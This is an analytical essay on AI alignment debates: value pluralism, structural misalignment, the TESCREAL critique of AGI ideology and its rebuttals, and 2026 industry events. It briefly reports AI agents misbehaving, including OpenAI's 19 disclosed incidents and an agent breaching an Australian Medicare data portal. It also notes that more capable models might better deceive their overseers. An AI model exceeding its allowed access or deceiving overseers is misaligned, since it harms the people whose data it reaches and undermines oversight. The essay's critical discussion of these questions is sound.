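Many alignment researchers would answer that defining values is not their job. Smart and colleagues quote Leike and colleagues, who in 2018 described their approach as "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", as long as people supply enough feedback. They also quote Burns and colleagues, who in 2023 assumed that a superhuman research model can be aligned well enough to avoid a catastrophe without first settling the hard philosophical questions.

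There is a good case for this division of labor, which is also the idea behind intent alignment. A hospice and a Catholic hospital may want different answers about assisted dying, but both need a model that reliably follows the rules they give it. Some aims also don't require choosing between moral traditions. As Jha and colleagues point out, almost nobody wants AI to take over, so people who give that danger low priority must find it implausible, which is a disagreement about facts.

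Jha and colleagues also show why technical work on alignment is not neutral about priorities. Training a model to make fewer false statements reduces misinformation, but researchers who fear an AI takeover may object that it also makes the model more competent, and so better at deceiving its overseers, unless other safeguards are added. Those who favor the training and those who object to it would both call their preference a technical judgment about alignment.

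Training methods can also restrict which values a model can learn. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer a neutral answer on assisted dying and 40 prefer one that condemns it. Standard training fits a single score to all their comparisons, so the neutral answer scores higher and the model gives it to everyone. More feedback from the same people would only make the model more confident. Developers could train a separate model for each group, but they would have to decide which groups get one.

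LaCroix makes a broader objection in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026). He borrows a framework from economics in which a principal delegates a task to an agent, and describes three ways an AI system can go wrong: its objective may be a poor substitute for what people want, the people in charge may be unable to check what it does, and it may serve some people at the expense of others. In his view, choosing values and encoding them both belong to the first problem, so a developer could do both perfectly and still have a system that nobody can inspect, or that works well for its owners and badly for everyone else.

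His example is software that predicts crime. The stated aim is to reduce crime, but developers train the software on arrests, which are a better measure of where police have been than of where crime occurs. The software sends officers back to the same neighborhoods, where they make more arrests, and the new data seem to confirm the prediction. The residents did not choose the objective and cannot examine the software. A better measure of crime would help, but it would not give them any say.

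A defender of the split could reply that making systems easier to inspect is also a technical problem, and that deciding whom a system serves is just part of choosing values. LaCroix answers that secrecy often comes from how companies organize themselves, and that people with no authority will lose the argument about values however good their case is. He seems right about police software. His answer means that the job isn't finished once engineers have encoded a well-chosen list of values. Separate technical research still has a point, though, and he says his account complements it.

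### Several sets of values or one fixed floor

Pluralistic alignment is an attempt to design AI that reflects or serves several sets of values instead of one. Kazeev and Phan, in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), summarize three versions from earlier work by Sorensen and colleagues. If a user asked about assisted dying, a model with Overton pluralism would set out the range of reasonable positions. A model with distributional pluralism would give different answers in the same proportions as the public. A steerable model would take a Catholic or a secular view on request.

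All three would help the 40 outvoted raters. LaCroix welcomes such methods but doubts that companies will use them fully, because a single consistent way of answering is easier to sell and maintain. The methods also don't show whether a model does what its makers say.

Hong, Eiger and colleagues (2026) satirize the idea in *Slurry-as-a-Service*. Their fictional company sells software that selects people, mostly the elderly, to be minced into nutritious slurry. The company surveys 32 communities and adjusts the software until each group is minced at the rate its community prefers. Customers choose from moral templates such as "Dignity-First Mulching", and the people selected have ten seconds to appeal. William Agnew, a co-author, also worked on the 2022 study.

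The joke works because the software does well on a kind of test that is actually used. A measure of how closely a system matches a community's preferences cannot show that the system should not exist. Hong and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not consider all alignment work evil, and that they object to treating values as a technical problem when this allows harmful systems to go ahead. The joke is less fair as a criticism of pluralistic alignment in general, since the leading proposals already exclude hateful or unreasonable answers. But someone has to decide which answers are unreasonable, and matching preferences more closely won't settle that.

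Kazeev and Phan want developers to make that decision openly. They propose that a model should aim at competence within fixed limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and should adapt to local values only within those limits. A model that faithfully represents every group's prejudices, they write, "gives bias a menu". Their case rests on what majorities believe. About 30% of adults worldwide, and most adults in some countries, think that bringing up a child properly requires physical punishment.

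They expect the objection that this floor is a product of Western culture, and they partly accept it. They argue that each part is judged by something other than popularity: accuracy by reality, competence by results, honesty by what the model itself represents as true, and lawfulness by whether officials apply rules predictably. They respond to the complaint that a fixed floor is undemocratic by arguing that majorities have often supported discrimination, and that current training follows the preferences of whichever raters a company happened to pay.

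The floor works well against bribery, one of Kazeev and Phan's main examples, but much less well against some of the others. They report that 67 countries criminalize consensual same-sex relations, and a state can enforce such a law predictably. They say that lawfulness does not mean obeying every statute, but their test of predictable enforcement does not rule this one out. A slurry company could also meet all four requirements where its business was legal, if it was honest about the ingredients. Kazeev and Phan would stop it with the separate safety rules that they say should remain in place against lawful but harmful requests. Those rules would have to be based on something like autonomy, justice or respect for persons, which the floor leaves out and which Birhane and colleagues did not find in any of the 100 papers they studied.

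## The TESCREAL paper on the ideology and interests behind AGI

Unlike Birhane and colleagues, who studied research papers, Gebru and Torres studied the beliefs of the people who set AGI as a goal and pay for the work. They used leading figures' writings, journalists' reports on projects and funding, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism.

The acronym began as a way to save space. Torres explained at a public event before the paper came out, transcribed in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, that lists of affiliations kept interrupting the draft. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, was a transhumanist who had taken part in the Extropian movement, was close to a leading Cosmist and had helped to found longtermism. The table lists the seven ideologies and some people linked to them, following Globaia's guide to the paper, *A field guide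 to the ideologies behind the AGI race*.

| Ideology | Main idea | People |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance themselves until they become "posthuman" | Julian Huxley, Nick Bostrom |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespans should grow without limit, with help from free markets | Max More |
| Singularitarianism | AI that improves itself will surpass people and transform history | Ray Kurzweil |
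| Cosmism | Posthumans and sentient AI should spread through space and re-engineer it | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and AI is among the most important things to reason about | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good they can | William MacAskill, Toby Ord |
| Longtermism | Shaping the far future matters more than almost anything happening today | Hilary Greaves, William MacAskill |

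Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test a system that has no defined use. They claim that the goal of AGI descends from eugenics by way of transhumanism, and that the eugenicists' prejudices are still common among people who pursue that goal. They also argue that the language of safety lets companies gather power and avoid accountability.

The conclusion that AGI serves a narrow group's interests depends mostly on the claim about safety testing, along with evidence about who pays for AGI and who benefits from it. That claim would hold even if everyone in the industry had good intentions. The history of eugenics might explain why some rich people want AGI, but a company that cared only about money could build the same system and harm the same people.

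### Testing a system with no defined use

Gebru and Torres call a system unscoped if nobody can list every situation in which it has to work. They contrast such systems with tools that have one defined job, such as translating a particular language. A chatbot is unscoped because its users may ask about a mole, a will or assisted dying. A program for spotting skin cancer has one defined job, so an engineer testing it can decide in advance which skin types and cameras to include and how many mistakes to allow, and can then check its answers against biopsies.

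The people who want AGI disagree on what it is. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", while Goertzel and his co-editor Cassio Pennachin described a program with its own "thoughts, worries, feelings", so a test for one would be of little use for the other.

One of the paper's examples is Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised in 2022 as able to summarize academic papers, solve math problems and more. Users soon got it to write authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects from crushed glass to antisemitism, and Meta withdrew the public demo after three days. But Galactica was supposed to help with science, so writing nonsense about crushed glass was a failure at its intended job. It seems more likely that Meta skipped tests than that the system couldn't be tested.

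Developers can also test a general model for particular dangers without listing all its uses, and a hospital can test the same model on the one task it needs. Medical boards likewise license doctors without watching them treat every disease, but examiners know roughly how people fail, and testers know less about how models fail. A doctor who passes an exam on dosages is unlikely to break into another hospital's records when asked to find a file.

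AI agents are less predictable than narrow programs. By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes how an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. It is still too strong to say that general agents "cannot be tested", but passing a test is weaker evidence of how a general agent will behave than of how a program that only looks at moles will.

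### From eugenics to AGI

The historical argument starts with Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. Eugenicists wanted to improve the human stock by encouraging "fit" people to have children and preventing others from having them. California forcibly sterilized people from 1909 until 1979. In 1957 the biologist Julian Huxley, soon to be president of the British Eugenics Society, named transhumanism and wrote that humanity could transcend itself by controlling heredity. Goertzel and Pennachin edited the first book on AGI in 2007, and Goertzel's aim was "transhuman AGI". Shane Legg, who had suggested the term "artificial general intelligence", co-founded DeepMind in 2010.

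Gebru said at the Truthdig event that she had expected an indirect connection and was surprised to find a direct one. Torres distinguished two waves of eugenics. The first tried to control who had children, and the second, which followed advances in genetic engineering, hopes to redesign people with technology. Supporters call the second wave "liberal" because it leaves the choice to individuals, but Torres thinks that in practice it would restrict freedom too.

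The paper's own chronology complicates this history. The 1955 proposal for the workshop that launched AI research already aimed at machines capable of "the most advanced human thought activities", two years before Huxley's essay. Transhumanists therefore did not invent the ambition, though they may have revived and renamed it.

An idea's origin also doesn't determine what is wrong with it now. Galton helped invent correlation and regression, and medical researchers use both without sharing his views on breeding. The origin matters if people still rely on the original assumptions. Eugenicists assumed that people can be ranked by intelligence as a single quantity, and that a population with more of it is better. Someone who wants AGI because they think more intelligent beings are more valuable still relies on much of this, while an insurer that wants software to process claims does not.

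The funding shows more about how the laboratories began than about what sustains them. Globaia lists more than $1.6 million from the investor Peter Thiel to Yudkowsky's institute, $30 million from the effective altruist funder Open Philanthropy to OpenAI, and $500 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's companies to Anthropic, out of the $704 million it raised in its first year. But Microsoft's reported investment in OpenAI reached $10 billion in 2023, over 300 times Open Philanthropy's grant. According to a report cited in the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits, a definition that commercial interest is enough to explain.

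### How common the prejudices are

Gebru and Torres support their claim that eugenicist attitudes survive mostly by quoting leading figures. They cite messages from a 1996 Extropian mailing list in which prominent members ranked races by intelligence. They also cite admiration for the work of Charles Murray, a writer known for his claims about race and IQ, and an account by Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, of an internal scoring scheme that deducted points from candidates with an IQ of 100 and added points only for IQs above 120.

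Some of this is ugly, and it involves influential people. But Gebru and Torres call the attitudes "pervasive", a claim about how many people hold them. Unlike Birhane and colleagues' counts, a collection of the worst quotations can't be turned into a proportion. To test the claim, someone would have to survey people who work on AGI and compare them with, say, other engineers of the same age and income.

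The claim that prejudiced people produce harmful systems also needs evidence. Text from the web and a crude word filter can make a model treat gay men unfairly even if every engineer on the project is gay. A newer book, *Disabling Intelligences*, avoids this problem. It argues, according to Quinn's (2026) essay of the same name, that AI systems themselves act as engines of discrimination. Researchers can check that by looking at what the systems do, whatever their makers believe.

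### Brennan's reply

Brennan accepts part of the case. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely because he expects AGI to wipe out humanity, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Yet both assume AI will strongly shape humanity's future and that intelligent beings descended from us should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections would strike a medieval peasant more than their quarrels. The TESCREAL label can help outsiders see such shared assumptions.

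Brennan objects that Torres infers the beliefs of everyone in a debate from the assumptions behind it. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to live forever or colonize space.

Gebru and Torres say in their paper that the ideologies drive the race to build AGI even though not everyone who works on AGI accepts them. At the Truthdig event, Gebru said that rationalists and effective altruists need not be transhumanists. Torres holds that people who fear AGI and people who want to speed it up differ mainly in how likely they think it is to kill everyone. DAIR quotes Torres as saying that effective altruists and accelerationists have "more or less identical" visions of the future.

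But the difference over probability determines whether someone wants to build AGI or ban it, and it would be odd to count a person campaigning to stop AGI among those whose interests it serves. The concession also narrows the claim to founders and funders, whose influence Gebru and Torres then have to show case by case.

Much of the argument about longtermism is about multiplying small probabilities by very large numbers of future people. Bostrom estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10<sup>58</sup> future people, most of them digital. By that estimate, an action that cuts the risk of extinction by one part in 10<sup>40</sup> saves an expected 10<sup>18</sup> lives, more than a hundred million times the number of people alive today. Torres fears that people who accept such calculations could justify almost anything. Gebru recalled someone telling her more than ten years earlier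 that even a minute chance of AI killing everyone made it the most important problem in the world.

Brennan answers that people who devote their careers to AI risk generally think the danger is large and near, and that longtermist philosophers treat the arguments about tiny chances as paradoxes to solve. On this account, the dispute is about facts. Someone who thinks AI might cause extinction within 30 years will worry more about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change. Later in the essay, Brennan writes that the disagreement is "entirely and exclusively" about what utopia should look like. The two claims can't both be right, and the one about facts is more convincing, because a parent who thinks AI will probably kill her children has reason to fear it whether or not she likes space colonies.

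Brennan mostly answers Torres's own articles rather than the joint paper, and says little about unscoped systems. But those articles show that Torres and Gebru differ on the risk of extinction. Torres has written that a global catastrophe is almost certain if technology keeps developing at its current rate, and supports a moratorium on AI research. Gebru thinks the talk of extinction is overblown. Accepting everything in the paper therefore doesn't settle whether to fear extinction.

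### Whom the talk of safety serves

Gebru and Torres point out that a company working on AGI can call itself an "AI safety" organization, and they give examples of people harmed by the race to build it. In 2023 Time reported that Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour labeling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters. The chief technology officer of Lesan AI, a startup that translates Ethiopian languages, said investors walked away because they believed OpenAI and Meta had made his company obsolete, although large models performed poorly in those languages.

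These harms are real, but talk of extinction did not obviously cause or hide them. Lesan's investors, for example, left because they thought the big models were good, not out of fear of extinction.

Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, made a more relevant remark. When someone asked him about present harms such as biometric surveillance, he replied that once we are all extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". That is plainly a reason to pay less attention to surveillance. But his institute organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, so the remark is hard to read as an attempt to help the AI companies.

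Elon Musk fits the argument better. He signed the letter and then started an AI company, xAI. Gebru said at the event that he announced it the next day, although Globaia's timeline puts the founding three months later. She considers him perfectly consistent because he warns of an apocalypse whenever someone else controls the technology. She also called the ideology a "secular religion" that suits billionaires, because they can follow it by trying to save humanity, without giving up their money or treating their workers better.

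In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025), who also wrote the book *The AI Con*, focus more on money. They call AGI a vague term that helps technology moguls avoid accountability while collecting private investment and public funds. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) extends the complaint to the term "AI", which she says has been a marketing label since 1955 and covers unrelated things such as translation software and chess programs. That description fit the field better ten years ago, when those were separate programs, than it does now that one language model can translate, write software and prove theorems.

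People may promise AGI to raise money, because they sincerely believe it is coming, or both. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, combines the two explanations. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, and she writes that much of its pitch to investors depended on the claim that the industry is about to create AGI or something beyond it. She calls this hype, but says it grows out of beliefs once confined to the fringes of the industry. The pitch is good evidence that promises of AGI raise money, but weaker evidence that warnings do, since warnings tend to make investors nervous.

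Gebru has since given a more specific account. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that company leaders market their systems as superintelligent "instead of discussing faulty, unreliable systems", and lobby to police themselves so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. She called the result regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage.

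Two days before that interview, President Trump and executives from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta signed voluntary safety standards. Her theory predicts voluntary standards. But *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) quotes Trump praising a "very big lead" and an industry that might outdo the Industrial Revolution. The companies seem to have benefited at least as much from national pride as from fear.

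In a November interview with Duran (2026), *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Gebru described the coded message as a promise of utopia if the right people control AI and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She thought OpenAI and Anthropic had been playing up the danger to sell shares and win defense contracts, and were now using the danger as an excuse not to sell shares. Both may be true, but her explanation fits selling and not selling equally well, so it needs other evidence, such as internal documents about why the companies chose their words.

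### Three events of 2026

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, and model evaluators would not have needed a license. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

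This is among the best evidence for Gebru's view. A company known for its warnings had privately drafted rules that would rarely stop it from doing anything. But safety advocates called the bill weak and preferred a stronger one already before Congress. Because they are the keenest users of the language of safety, their criticism is evidence that this language does not only protect companies.

OpenAI's published incidents also complicate both sides' arguments. A company that wanted to avoid discussing faulty systems would be unlikely to publish 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. But the Australian government did not learn of the June breach of its Medicare portal until September. The breach also suggests that an agent can be both "faulty" and "powerful", since this one was able to get into a government system and did so when it shouldn't have.

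On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. Calling a model "too powerful to release" can be flattering to the company that made it, but withholding the model is expensive because the company can't sell access to it.

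How much these warnings should count depends on how much more likely a company is to issue them when the danger is real than when it isn't. Suppose a skeptic puts the chance that the danger is real at 10%. If a company would issue its warning 90% of the time either way, she should stay at 10% after hearing it. If it would warn 90% of the time when the danger was real and 30% of the time when it wasn't, she should move to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.27), or 25%. A profit motive makes a company more likely to warn when the danger isn't real, which brings her estimate back toward 10%. She should go below 10% only if the company would be more likely to warn when the danger wasn't real than when it was.

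By that measure, employees who could lose money by speaking up deserve more weight than an executive who is raising money. The movement's history is also relevant, because some people joined these companies already fearing AI and might be alarmed by a strong model whether or not it was dangerous. The Medicare breach doesn't depend on what anyone at OpenAI believed, but Australia's prime minister called its direct effects minor, and it is weak evidence about extinction.
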